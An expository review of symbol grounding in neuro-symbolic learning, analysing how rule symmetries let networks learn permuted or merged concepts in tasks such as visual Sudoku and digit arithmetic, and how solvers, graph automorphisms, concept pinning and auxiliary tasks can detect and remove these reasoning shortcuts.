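In visual Sudoku, each cell contains an image of a handwritten digit. In one version of the task, the network sees complete boards labeled only as valid or invalid. A classifier shared across cells can permute the digits in any way and still fit the labels, because validity depends only on which cells match. Adding more boards doesn't change this. Valid boards are enough to rule out merging two digits, since every row contains all the digits and a merge would create a repetition. Exactly 9! groundings therefore fit the labels of a 9 × 9 task, and 4! (24) fit those of a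 4 × 4 task.

Researchers mostly use the smaller size. *Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-symbolic Systems* (2024) trains on 50 to 500 boards and notes that swapping any two digits throughout a solution produces another solution. This symmetry is an advantage for its method, because it helps the training algorithm move between possible readings of a board. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses 300 boards, half of them valid, and creates the invalid ones by repeating a digit in a row, column or block.

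*Think-Verify-Revise* (2026) describes the benchmark ViSudo-PC, whose 4 × 4 boards contain digits, English letters, Japanese characters or items of clothing. The rule is the same in every case, since any four kinds of image can replace the digits. A network can therefore judge boards of clothing perfectly even if its output named "shirt" responds to shoes.

Adding an inequality between two cells would remove the ambiguity. Suppose the label is "yes" only if the board is valid and its first cell contains a smaller digit than its second. For any digits *a* < *b*, some valid board starts with *a* and *b*, so a mapping of the digits that preserves all the labels must also preserve their order. Only the identity does this.

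### SATNet and grids with labelled blanks

In the other version of visual Sudoku, the task is to solve a puzzle. The input contains images for the given cells and blanks for the rest, and the training label is the completed grid, written as digits. This label rules out the digit permutations, even if it covers only the blank cells.

To see why, suppose that the Sudoku rules are fixed and each puzzle *x* has a unique solution. If the classifier permutes the digits by $\sigma$, the solver receives a renamed puzzle, and its solution is the renamed version of the original one:

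$$\text{solve}(\sigma(x)) = \sigma(\text{solve}(x))$$

A blank that should contain a 4 now contains $\sigma(4)$, which is wrong unless $\sigma(4) = 4$. If every digit appears in some blank in the training data, only the identity gets all the labels right. The constraints have the same 9! symmetries as before, but the label now contains the names of the digits. For example, if a row has one image and eight labelled blanks, the image must show the digit missing from the labels.

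A unique grounding can still be hard to learn, as the early history of this task shows. In 2019, Wang, Donti, Wilder and Kolter introduced SATNet, a network layer that learns logical rules from examples. Combined with a digit classifier, it solved 63.2% of the test puzzles, and many readers took this as evidence that it had learned the digits and the rules together.

*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in that result. The training loss also compared the outputs for the given cells with their correct digits. SATNet leaves the given cells unchanged, so this comparison trained the classifier directly on labelled images. When Chang and colleagues removed the comparison, the system solved 0% of the puzzles, and the classifier never did better than chance. Accuracy stayed at 97.6% on puzzles given as digits instead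 of images.

The labels for the blanks still determine the digits, so symmetry doesn't explain this failure. But a system can use those labels to identify an image only if it already has the rules, and SATNet had to learn the rules from images it couldn't yet classify.

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, found a way around the problem by separating the two kinds of information. They called the version without labels for the given cells "ungrounded". They first sorted the images into nine groups by appearance alone, which was about 95.6% accurate but didn't reveal which group was which digit. That left the 9! possible assignments of digits to groups. They then trained SATNet on the group numbers and compared its outputs for the blanks with the labels. For group *i* and digit *j*, they computed

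$$\hat P_{ij} = \exp(-\text{BCE}(y_j, \hat y_i))$$

where $y_j$ marks the cells whose label is *j*, and $\hat y_i$ contains the predicted probabilities that the cells belong to group *i*. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is zero when the two agree perfectly, so the matrix entry is close to 1 if group *i* is the digit *j* and much smaller otherwise. Once the matrix showed a clear permutation, they fixed it and continued with ordinary training.

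This method solved 64.8% of the ungrounded puzzles, almost as many as the 66.5% that SATNet solved with the leaked labels in Topan and colleagues' own runs. It required the initial groups to be at least about 88% accurate, and four of ten grouping runs did not reach that accuracy. Topan and colleagues also permuted the digit codes given to a trained SATNet for puzzles without images. It performed identically without retraining, so its learned rules had the same symmetry as the real ones.

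Later systems learned the digits and the rules together. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports 74.8% of whole boards correct on ungrounded puzzles, and the model's accuracy on the given digits and on the blanks rose at about the same time during training. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) controls the order of the training puzzles. It starts with grids that have only 17 digit images, so that labels cover the other 64 cells, and adds grids with more images in later rounds.

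## Which ambiguities trained networks fall into

The symmetries of a rule determine which relabellings of the concepts leave every label unchanged, and a network's architecture limits which of these relabellings it can carry out. Training then selects one of the remaining outcomes. Xu considers symmetry, architecture and optimisation separately, and uses networks trained on digit arithmetic to see how much each contributes to errors in practice.

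### Sums and products with ten seeds

Xu's standard model is a small convolutional network that processes two digits, one image at a time, and is trained only on their sum or their product. For each task, Xu trained ten networks with different random seeds, each on 6,000 random pairs, without leaving out any combination of digits. All of them predicted more than 99.8% of the training labels correctly. Xu then ran them on the same 2,000 new pairs, 20 for each of the 100 combinations of digits. Xu also repeated the whole experiment with a separate network for each of the two positions.

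| Task and architecture | Both digits right | Wrong digits, right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, shared network | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| Product, shared network | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |
| Sum, separate networks | 19,312 | 1 | 687 |
| Product, separate networks | 19,264 | 101 | 635 |

All 94 label-preserving errors made by the shared networks were on pairs whose product is 0. The two tasks have 49 labels with more than one solution. For 48 of them, the solutions form a single orbit when each position has its own permutation. The only exception is the product 0, because zero times anything is 0. The networks made no label-preserving errors on the other 48 labels in 34,800 readings.

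These errors are mistakes on single inputs. Neither rule has a system-wide symmetry, and the networks read more than 98% of all digits correctly. In a typical case, a network reports (0, 3) for an image pair that shows (0, 1), although it usually recognises a 1.

In 66 of the 94 cases, the network read the zero correctly but misread the other digit as a different non-zero digit, which gives a pair in the same orbit as the true pair. In 26 cases it misread the other digit as a second zero, and in two cases it misread one of two zeros. These 28 errors give a pair in a different orbit, so symmetries relate about 70% of the errors to the true pair.

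### One mistake or two

The errors occur exactly where the symmetry analysis finds several orbits. This supports the analysis less strongly than it may seem, because a single orbit means only that any label-preserving error would stay within that orbit, as Xu acknowledges, and errors could still occur there.

The number of digits the network must misread explains more directly where the errors occur. If one digit is 0 and the network reads it correctly, it can misread the other without changing the product. If the product is not 0, misreading only one digit changes it, so the network has to misread both in a way that cancels out.

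We can estimate how often each should happen. The product networks misread about 1.5% of the digits. Each network's 2,000 test pairs included 360 with exactly one zero and 20 with two, so it had 400 chances to misread a digit next to a zero. At 1.5%, we would expect about six such errors per network. Two mistakes that cancel are much rarer. If the misreadings were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, we would expect less than half an error in all 34,800 readings of the other labels together.

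Xu refined this calculation by simulating independent errors at the rates at which each trained network confuses particular digits. The simulation predicts 6.2 label-preserving errors per network, 99.9% of them at the product 0. Ordinary misreadings and the structure of multiplication therefore explain why these errors concentrate at 0.

The same estimate explains why twelve other labels stayed free of errors. Under the stricter definition for a shared network, which applies one permutation to both positions, the even sums from 2 to 16 and the products 4, 9, 16 and 36 also have more than one orbit. For example, a network could report (0, 2) for a pair that shows (1, 1), although no shared permutation maps one to the other. Such an error takes two cancelling mistakes, so we would expect only about 0.2 of them in the 12,000 readings of these labels, and none occurred. Less accurate networks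 might well make such errors.

Xu concludes that a symmetry analysis is "a map of candidate failure sites rather than a forecast". The data support this, but we can't tell from them whether the number of orbits affects the error rate, because the only label with several orbits under both definitions is also the only one where a single mistake is enough.

CLE4EVR with its sizes included could separate the two explanations. Its 108 matching solutions form a single orbit under per-position permutations, but misreading one object's size never changes the label. If the number of required mistakes is what matters, networks should make many label-preserving errors there despite the single orbit.

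### Moving the zero

The training loss does little to correct a digit next to a zero. If the network gives the two images probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being a 0, then

$$p(\text{product} = 0) = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Once $p_1$ is close to 1, the second image has little effect on the probability of the correct label. The derivative of that probability with respect to $p_2$ is $1 - p_1$, which is 0.01 when $p_1$ is 0.99. This small gradient still pushes $p_2$ up, which is the wrong direction when the second digit isn't a zero. This may contribute to the 26 cases in which a network mistook a non-zero digit for a second zero.

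To test whether the errors depend on the digit 0 or on its role in the rule, Xu changed which digit is absorbing. The new rule adds 3 to each digit, drops any carry, and multiplies the results. A 7 then acts as 0, an 8 as 1 and a 0 as 3. Xu renamed the products so that the label for any pair containing a 7 is 7. Networks retrained with ten seeds made 33 label-preserving errors, all on pairs labelled 7. The errors therefore depend on the digit's role, as the counting argument predicts.

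Giving each position its own network changed little. With separate networks, all 101 label-preserving errors on products again occurred at label 0, and 72 (71%) stayed within the orbit of the true pair. On sums, one network output (7, 2) for a pair showing (2, 7). This was the only label-preserving error at any of the 48 other labels under either architecture. It is consistent with the estimate of less than half an error per architecture, especially since handwritten 2s and 7s look alike.

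Separate networks can relabel concepts in more ways than a shared network can. This does not affect the errors in this experiment, because a network can misclassify a single image without relabelling any concept.

Xu also tried two ways to reduce the errors on products of 0, but neither worked. Penalising the entropy of the digit next to the zero left 95 errors, compared with 93 without the penalty. Supplying the correct digits for a quarter of these pairs left 101, compared with 94 without them. According to Xu, the networks learn to recognise each digit mainly from the 90% of pairs in which its partner isn't a zero, so they already read it about as well as they can.

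### More errors than the baseline

The shared networks made an average of 9.4 label-preserving errors each, compared with 6.2 in the simulation. They made more than the simulation for all ten seeds, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2.3 to 4.2. Xu attributes the difference to optimisation but notes that this is an interpretation rather than a measurement.

The choice of test images is a more likely explanation. A network that processes one image at a time outputs the same value for an image of a 3 whether the other image shows a 0 or an 8. Its error count at the product 0 therefore depends only on which images are paired with zeros. All ten networks processed the same 2,000 pairs, so a few badly written digits next to zeros would raise the count for every seed. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it only reflects variation between seeds.

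The numbers fit this explanation. If errors were independent and averaged 9.4 per network, the count would vary between networks with a standard deviation of about 3. Xu's confidence interval for the average, from 8.6 to 10.4, implies a standard deviation of only about 1.5, which suggests that the networks mostly fail on the same images. When 7 is the absorbing digit, different images are next to it, and the average falls to 3.3 errors. Assuming these networks read digits about as accurately, that is about as far below the expected count of 6.2 as 9.4 is above it. The count would vary by roughly 2.5 from one draw of test images to the next, so neither result is unusual.

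Shuffling the test images among the pairs would show whether the images are responsible for the excess. If they are, the excess should disappear on average. Until this is done, the excess is weak evidence that training makes these errors more common.

### Twenty thousand errors in one orbit

The rules for sums and products fix every digit, so these experiments could not produce a system-wide relabelling. But the matching rule of CLE4EVR allows 24 equally good groundings. Xu trained 20 networks on it, ten with one classifier for each type of attribute and ten with one for each position, supervised only on whether the two objects match.

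Xu represented each attribute value by a random vector rather than using images, and added Gaussian noise at a level chosen to make label-preserving errors frequent. The experiment therefore does not show how often such errors occur with real or rendered images.

On 30,000 readings of matching scenes, the networks made 20,223 label-preserving errors, and every one stayed within the orbit of the true scene. This was certain in advance because the 12 matching solutions form a single orbit, so any wrong report that still matches is in the same orbit as the true scene, even if it is generated at random. The result is a useful check that Xu's software computes orbits and sorts errors correctly, but it doesn't test the theory.

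The networks did affect one result, the share of errors that the padded definition would have left unexplained. This was 88.5% with classifiers shared between objects and 78.1% with separate ones. The architecture need not have caused this gap, because the share would fall by about nine percentage points if just one network in ten settled on the single swap that the padded definition covers.

The same 20 networks could have tested the equal-chance argument, which predicts that at most one run in 24 ends in the intended grounding, or fewer than one of the 20 on average. However, Xu pools the errors of all networks, which mixes system-wide relabellings with isolated mistakes. If each network had ended in one of the 24 groundings at random and made no other errors, it would have reported the wrong attributes for 11 out of 12 matching scenes on average. The actual share was 67%, but the two figures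 can't be compared directly because noise also leads to reports that don't match at all.

### Relabelling every input

A concept confusion matrix shows system-wide relabellings. Its rows are the true values, its columns are the reported values, and each cell shows how often the two occur together. A correct network fills only the diagonal. A network that permutes the values fills one cell in each row and each column, while one that merges values leaves some columns empty.

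Bortolotti and colleagues show a clear permutation in a network that learned the addition table along with the digits, where none of the ten outputs has its usual meaning. The output named 7 stands for a 0 and the one named 0 stands for a 4, so the learned table gives 8 as the sum of "0" and "0". Because the network can adjust the table to match, all 10! ways of naming the digits are equally good. This single example shows that such permutations occur, but not how often. The concept scores in the same paper can't show how often they occur either, because reported values are matched to true ones before scoring, which hides a pure permutation.

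In 2023, Marconato and colleagues compared three methods using fixed rules. The training data contained every combination of concepts. For each method, they trained networks until 30 had reached a near-optimal likelihood, then counted how many of those 30 had learned a shortcut.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks | Any method, reading each bit or digit on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
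| XOR of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% | 0% |

In the first three columns, one network received all bits or both digits at once. Processing each bit or digit separately removed every shortcut, so the architecture determines the outcome here.

For three-bit XOR, a network that takes all the bits as input can reorder the positions in 3! = 6 ways and negate an even number of bits in four ways. These 24 relabellings limit the chance of success to 1 in 24, or about one success in 30 runs. With that chance, all 30 runs would fail more than a quarter of the time, so the result agrees with the equal-chance argument but doesn't test it precisely.

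The sum's only symmetry is the exchange of the two positions. If every run had ended in the intended grounding or its exchanged version, about half would have succeeded, but only one of the 30 DeepProbLog networks did. Most of the failures must therefore come from groundings that no symmetry produces. If all of the roughly 10⁷⁸ groundings were equally likely, even one success would be practically impossible, so networks that see both digits still tend towards some groundings more than others.

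One result from the same paper seems to contradict the equal-chance argument. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the products of three pairs, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), whose labels are 0, 0 and 3. Swapping 1 and 3 preserves the solution sets of both labels, so about half of the runs should confuse the two digits. Over ten runs with DeepProbLog, the concept score averaged 37.6 out of 100 (standard deviation 0.2), and the published confusion matrix shows that only 0 was recognized correctly. With Logic Tensor Networks, the average was 78.1 (standard deviation 0.4), and only 2 was misrecognized.

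Such small deviations mean that all ten runs of each method ended the same way. If each run were an independent coin toss, a method's ten runs would all agree once in 512 times. Either something in the training distinguished 1 from 3, or the runs were not independent, for example because they shared their starting weights, but the averages alone don't show which.

### Networks that merge values

Symmetries make groundings equally likely, but training can favour a grounding that merges values over one that doesn't. The simplest case again has three pairs, now with the sums 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. Only the correct grounding and one other fit all three sums. The other reads the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4, which merges 0 and 2. Marconato and colleagues trained networks ten times with each of three methods and measured average concept scores of 0.0 out of 100, so no run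 found the correct grounding. Only the Semantic Loss networks also predicted the sums well, with a label score of 99.5. If the two groundings were equally likely, the chance of all ten runs missing the correct one would be 1 in 1,024.

The Semantic Loss networks in these experiments predict the label with an additional neural layer, so they can get the sum right even if their reported digits don't add up to it. MNIST-EvenOdd, a task with more alternatives, gives similar evidence without this complication. Networks train on eight sums, each of only even or only odd digits, and 36 groundings fit every sum. (Marconato and colleagues report 49, but solving their eight equations gives 36.) Eleven of the 36 read all the even digits correctly, all the odd digits correctly, or both.

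Logic Tensor Networks reached a label score of 98.1 on this task, but an average concept score of 0.3 over ten runs. A single run ending in one of the eleven partly or fully correct groundings would have raised that average to about 5, so none of the runs did. If all 36 groundings were equally likely, the chance of all ten runs missing those eleven would be less than 3%.

The confusion matrices show where the networks ended up instead. In the DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks runs with the best label scores, the networks used only three of the ten digits. Just two of the 36 groundings do this:

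| Digits that the network reports | Reading of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Reading of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 6 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 2, 4, 6 |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 |

Two methods converge on such rare groundings, which suggests that training tends to produce networks that distinguish as few values as possible. Bortolotti and colleagues call this tendency simplicity bias.

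Merging can also occur without such a preference. When the label is the parity of a sum, Bortolotti and colleagues found an average collapse score of 0.36 over five DeepProbLog runs, so the networks used between six and seven of the ten digits on average. If a grounding were chosen at random from the more than 19 million valid ones, each digit could receive any of the five values of the right parity. A given value would then remain unused with probability $(4/5)^5 \approx 0.33$, which is also the expected collapse score. Merging is common here because permutations are so rare among the groundings that fit.

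The networks' digit accuracy was 0.47, whereas a network that consistently used six or seven values would score about 0.64 after matching. The networks probably also gave different values to different images of the same digit, which doesn't affect the label if the values have the right parity. Of the five systems that also had to learn the parity rule, three merged more digits than DeepProbLog, with collapse scores from 0.66 to 0.80, and two merged fewer, with scores of 0.22 and 0.01.

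Merging also occurs with more complex images. Bortolotti and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on rendered scenes with two to four objects, whose three classes depend on shapes, sizes, materials and two of eight colours. They measured a label score of 0.99, a concept score of 0.25 and a collapse score of 0.57. The rules don't use the other six colours, so a network can merge them without affecting any label.

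Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog ten times on the dashcam photographs of BDD-OIA and measured average scores of 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. For certain actions, the confusion matrices show that the network predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene. This loses more information than exchanging pedestrians and red lights would, because a network that exchanges them still gives the two different labels.

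## Finding and breaking the symmetries of a rule set

A confusion matrix reveals a relabelling only after somebody has trained a network and annotated the concepts in a set of images. The rules are available before training, so a developer can work out then which groundings they allow and decide what extra information would remove the unwanted ones.

### Listing the groundings that fit

Takemura and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver lists everything that fits the description. Their program for the four-image problem has four parts:

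1. It declares the four kinds of image and the values 0 to 3.
2. A choice rule gives each kind of image exactly one value. An optional second rule gives each value to exactly one kind of image, so that no two kinds share a value.
3. Each sum becomes a prohibition. The line `:- value(n0,V0), value(n3,V3), V0+V3 != 3.` discards every grounding whose values for the images of 0 and 3 don't add up to 3.
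4. A last prohibition discards the intended grounding.

Before the last step, the procedure checks that the intended grounding satisfies the rules. If it doesn't, the rules or their encoding contain a mistake. The solver then lists the remaining groundings, in this case the seven shortcuts. If none remain, the intended grounding is the only valid one. The solver needs the full list only for counting, since a single alternative is enough to show that the rules don't fix the meanings.

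With the optional rule in the second part, the program misses shortcuts that merge values, such as the two for MNAdd-Half, so leaving the rule out makes the check safer.

The same method works for complete training data. A shared digit classifier trained on sums has ten unknowns (the value it reports for each digit) and 100 conditions (one for each pair of digits). The number of conditions becomes a problem for tasks with many concepts. The counting tool in rsbench generates every possible combination of true concepts, which is 3,125 for MNAdd-Half but about 387 million for a Kandinsky task with 18 three-valued concepts. Takemura and colleagues avoid this by encoding only a few examples per task, but this lowers accuracy, as their repair results show.

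### Turning the solution set into a graph

A list of groundings doesn't show which of them come from symmetries. Testing every relabelling works for small tasks, but two separate digit classifiers allow (10!)² relabellings, about 1.3 × 10¹³. Xu therefore converts the solution set into a coloured graph and passes it to nauty, a program that finds all automorphisms of a graph. An automorphism rearranges the points of a graph so that connected points stay connected, and in a coloured graph it may exchange only points of the same colour.

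One suitable graph has a point for every value at every position and a point for every solution. Lines join each solution to the values it contains. The values of each position have their own colour, and the solutions have another. For the "yes" label of two-bit XOR, this gives two separate chains:

- *a* = 0, solution (0, 1), *b* = 1
- *a* = 1, solution (1, 0), *b* = 0

Exchanging the two chains preserves every colour and every line. It swaps the two values of *a* and the two values of *b*, so it negates both bits.

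For the rule "*a* or *b*", the three solutions link everything into one chain:

- *a* = 0, solution (0, 1), *b* = 1, solution (1, 1), *a* = 1, solution (1, 0), *b* = 0

Apart from the identity, the only rearrangement that preserves a chain is its reversal. The reversal would send *a* = 0 to *b* = 0, which have different colours, so the identity is the only value symmetry. If we give the values of *a* and *b* the same colour, the reversal becomes a symmetry that exchanges the two concepts.

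The method finds value symmetries because an automorphism permutes the values within each position and, by keeping the lines intact, turns the values of one solution into those of another, as the definition requires. Small changes to the graph let us find the other kinds of symmetry. For a shared classifier, we add one point for each value name and join it to that value's copies at all positions, which forces the copies to move together. For system-wide symmetries, we include every concept vector, not only the solutions of one label, and colour each vector by its label.

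Xu checked the graph method against exhaustive search on CLE4EVR and Kandinsky, and both divided the solutions into exactly the same orbits. But the graph needs a point for every solution, and one label of the driving task has 812,250 solutions. For that task, Xu used the rules' split into three independent blocks, which left only 768 candidate negations to test. The Fourier criterion for negations also needs a full table of the rule. The graph also can't show collapses, because an automorphism never merges two points, so finding them still requires the solver's list.

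### How hard the checks are

A yes/no question is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Is this input idle?" is in coNP because a single concept vector whose label changes when we negate the input proves that the input isn't idle. Xu shows that the question is coNP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other question in the class. A fast method that always answers it correctly could therefore be used to answer every question in coNP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

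The proof starts with any logical formula χ and adds a new input *x* to form the rule "*x* and χ". If some assignment makes χ true, the label for that assignment depends on *x*, so *x* isn't idle. If no assignment makes χ true, the label is always "no" and *x* is idle. We could therefore use a test for idle inputs to determine whether any given formula can be satisfied, which is the standard example of a hard problem. Xu also proves that the test gets no easier if we already know that every other input matters.

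Takemura and colleagues use a similar construction for groundings. They turn a formula into a rule set that always accepts the intended grounding and accepts any other exactly when it encodes an assignment that satisfies the formula. The number of shortcuts then equals the number of satisfying assignments. Deciding whether the intended grounding is unique is therefore coNP-complete, and counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

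The complexity of deciding whether a rule has any value symmetry is harder to classify. The rule "*x* and χ" no longer works as a test, because χ may have a symmetry unrelated to *x*. Xu therefore adds random XOR conditions to χ. With a probability that isn't too small, these conditions cut its solutions down to one, and no negation maps a single solution to itself. This shows that the problem is hard, but only with the help of randomness. Monotone rules don't require randomness, because only idle inputs can give them symmetries, and the problem for these rules is coNP-complete.

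These results all concern the worst case as rule sets grow. On Takemura and colleagues' eight benchmark tasks, each check took 0.29 to 0.53 seconds, though the solver stopped after 10,000 groundings.

### Pinning concepts

The most direct way to remove a shortcut is to pin a concept, which means fixing the value the network must output for one kind of image. In practice, someone labels a few images of a 1 as "1", and training penalizes the network for any other output on those images.

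How many values do we have to pin? Suppose that the valid one-to-one groundings form a single orbit under a group *G* of permutations that all positions share. Every valid grounding is then the intended one followed by some permutation σ in *G*. Pinning the images that show *v* removes every grounding with σ(*v*) ≠ *v*. If we pin all values in a set *B*, the intended grounding is the only one left exactly when

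$$\{\sigma \in G : \sigma(v) = v \text{ for every } v \in B\} = \{\text{identity}\}$$

The minimum number of labels needed is therefore the size of the smallest set in which only the identity leaves every value unchanged. Group theorists call such a set a base.

In the modulo-3 problem, both rotations move every value, so one label is enough. In the four-image problem, the eight groundings are the symmetries of a square with corners 0, 1, 3 and 2. Pinning 0 removes all of them except the identity and the reflection that swaps 1 and 2, and pinning 1 removes this reflection, so the problem needs two labels. (Takemura and colleagues state in their introduction that one pin leaves four of the eight groundings, but the worked example in their appendix correctly leaves two.) Pinning 3 instead of 1 would not help, because the first sum already determines the image of 3 once we know the image of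 0.

If *q* values are fully interchangeable, pinning *j* of them leaves (*q* − *j*)! groundings. This first reaches 1 when *j* = *q* − 1, so we have to label all values but one.

Takemura and colleagues give bounds on the number of labels needed, whether or not the groundings form a single orbit. With *M* valid groundings and *r* values, a learner needs at least $\lceil \log_r M \rceil$ labels, because each label can take at most *r* values. Labelling every kind of image on which valid groundings disagree is always enough.

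| Rule | Valid one-to-one groundings | Lower bound | Fewest labels | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor modulo 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Four images, two sums | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Whether the sum of two digits is odd | 28,800 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Whether a 9 × 9 Sudoku board is valid | 362,880 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The lower bound is too optimistic for Sudoku because no two kinds of image share a digit. The first answer has nine possible outcomes, the second has eight, and each later answer has one fewer. For one-to-one groundings, we can always lower the upper bound by one, since the last kind of image must get the only value left.

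Takemura and colleagues also propose always asking about the kind of image to which the remaining groundings give the most different values. When the groundings form an orbit, each answer divides the number remaining by the number of different values they give that image. In the four-image problem, the first answer reduces eight groundings to two, and the second leaves one. Choosing later questions based on earlier answers doesn't reduce the number of questions needed here, because a given set of questions leaves the same number of groundings whichever member of the orbit is intended.

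Collapses can raise the number of labels needed. When the output is the parity of a sum, eight labels, four for even digits and four for odd ones, exclude all one-to-one shortcuts. But a classifier that may merge digits can still give each unlabelled digit any of the five values of the right parity, so we need to label all ten digits.

A fully annotated object can replace several labels. The 24 groundings of CLE4EVR differ in the names of two colours, three shapes and two materials. Identifying the right one takes four labels if each names a single value, but two annotated objects are enough. An annotated red rubber cube settles the colours, the materials and one shape, and an annotated star settles the other two shapes.

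Labels for resolving a symmetry can be added after training. If the network has learned a grounding in the orbit, comparing its outputs with the true values on a base shows which permutation it learned, because no two different permutations in *G* agree on the whole base. Reordering the output units then undoes the permutation without further training. Using several images per value is safer, because a single misread image would suggest the wrong permutation. Reordering can't repair collapses or isolated errors.

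### Repairing the benchmark tasks

Takemura and colleagues automate pinning with a greedy algorithm. It runs the solver, takes any shortcut the solver finds, and pins one kind of image on which that shortcut differs from the intended grounding. It repeats this until no shortcut is left. They prove that removing *k* shortcuts takes at most *k* rounds, because each round removes at least one.

In the same algorithm, the number of rounds that add a pin cannot exceed the number of network outputs, which is a much smaller bound. Every shortcut that remains after a round agrees with all the pins so far, so the next pin must go to an unpinned output.

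They tested greedy repair and a random variant on eight tasks from rsbench, allowing groundings to repeat values and stopping after 100 rounds.

| Task | Network outputs | Pins with greedy repair | Pins with random repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | Failed | 7.1 on average, in 80% of runs |
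| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 | Failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | Failed | Failed |

In the digit tasks, the number of pins needed follows from the rules. In MNIST-EvenOdd, for example, the even and the odd digits each form a chain with one free shift, so each chain needs one pin. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, greedy repair succeeded only by pinning every output, at which point the concept labels determine the grounding without the rules.

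The failures on SDD-OIA and CLE4EVR probably come from the encoding or the implementation, and they are not evidence that these rule sets are hard to repair. By the bound above, greedy repair should need at most 21 pins on SDD-OIA and 8 on CLE4EVR, far fewer than 100. BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA also have the same rules and the same number of outputs, yet greedy repair failed only on SDD-OIA. Takemura and colleagues suggest that the rules of SDD-OIA are so weak that each pin removes too few groundings, and they call this consistent with their proof that finding a smallest repair is NP-hard. But that proof concerns a different problem, which is to choose the fewest pins from a fixed list that together cover all the outputs, when each pin may cover several. Finding *some* repair is easy, because pinning every output always works.

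Three simplifications affect the results for the visual and driving tasks:

- **Synthetic samples.** The program doesn't contain the full rules. It contains eight handmade examples for each driving task, four for CLE4EVR and two for Kandinsky. More groundings fit a few examples than fit complete data, so this exaggerates the ambiguity.
- **A cap of 10,000 solutions.** When groundings may repeat values, all four tasks reach the cap, and the true counts could be far higher. The cap doesn't affect the verdict that a task has shortcuts.
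- **A reduced Kandinsky.** The program covers a version of the task with 8 concepts instead of 18. A smaller task tends to have fewer shortcuts, while a rule represented by two examples allows more, so the count is neither an upper nor a lower bound for the full task.

The 21 pins for BDD-OIA show how much this matters. If the data are complete and each concept has its own detector, the traffic rules leave only the meaning of "follow" ambiguous, so labels for that one concept would be enough.

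### Adding a second task

A second task that uses the same concepts can take the place of concept labels. If we train a network on both tasks, a relabelling goes unnoticed only if it preserves the labels of both. With complete data, the symmetries that survive are exactly those common to the two groups:

$$G_{\text{both}} = G_1 \cap G_2$$

The same holds for collapses, since a grounding has to fit each task separately.

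Suppose a shared digit classifier learns from the last digit of the sum of two digits. Two groundings fit this label, the intended one and a shortcut that adds 5 to every digit and drops any carry. A second label, whether the product of the two digits is odd, rules out the shortcut. More than nine million groundings fit the second label alone, but all of them map odd digits to odd digits and even digits to even digits, while the shortcut swaps odd and even. For example, the shortcut reads two images of a 1 as 6 and 6, whose product is even, when the correct label is "odd". Only the intended grounding fits both labels, so no concept labels are needed to identify it.

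If we had chosen the parity of the *sum* as the second label, it would have ruled out no more groundings, because the last digit of the sum already determines whether the sum is odd. A second task helps only if it rules out a shortcut that the first allows. The number of groundings the second task allows on its own is a poor guide to whether it will help.

Giving the network the two labels separately also matters, because joining two rules by "and" can create new symmetries. Separate labels for "*a*" and "*a* or *b*" fix both concepts when each has its own detector, but the combined rule does not depend on *b*.

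The ambulance shows what a second task can do for safety. The ordinary rule of the simplified driving task leaves 186,624 groundings to a network that sees the whole scene. In an emergency, only a pedestrian is a reason to stop. If every training scene has both the ordinary and the emergency label, the eight concept vectors fall into three groups:

| Scene | Ordinary label | Emergency label | Concept vectors |
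|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Stop | Stop | 4 |
| Red light, no pedestrian | Stop | Go | 2 |
| Neither | Go | Go | 2 |

A grounding can now confuse a scene only with others in its group, which leaves 4⁴ × 2² × 2² = 4,096 groundings. All of them identify pedestrians correctly, but they can still be wrong about the green light, and about the red light in scenes that also contain a pedestrian. Training the network on the ambulance's rule therefore removes the danger that the shortcut posed when that rule was applied only after training.

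A second task can also make up for missing data. A network trained only on the sums 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2 can get both right while reading 0, 1 and 2 as 1, 0 and 1. Marconato and colleagues note that concepts learned this way fail at multiplication. If we also label the same two pairs with their products, the failure already shows up in training, because the network reads the pair (0, 2) as (1, 1) and predicts a product of 1 where the label is 0.

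### Why any representative won't do

Constraint solvers have dealt with symmetric solutions for decades, but their usual method doesn't carry over to learned concepts. Crawford, Ginsberg, Luks and Roy, whose work Xu cites, introduced symmetry-breaking predicates, which are extra conditions that restrict the search to representatives of each orbit. For example, a program that searches for completed Sudoku grids can require the first row to read 1 to 9 in order. This divides the number of grids by 362,880 and loses nothing of interest, because renaming the digits turns every excluded grid into one that remains.

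Suppose a network learns digits from boards labelled only as valid or invalid, and we add the condition that it must read the first row of some valid training board as 1 to 9 in order. This also breaks every symmetry. Only one grounding fits, and all successful training runs will agree on it. But if that row shows 5, 3, 4 and so on, the network has to call a 5 "1" and a 3 "2". A row picked without looking at the image has a 1 in 362,880 chance of giving the intended grounding. If somebody reads the row and puts its true digits in the condition instead of 1 to 9, the condition fixes all the meanings correctly.

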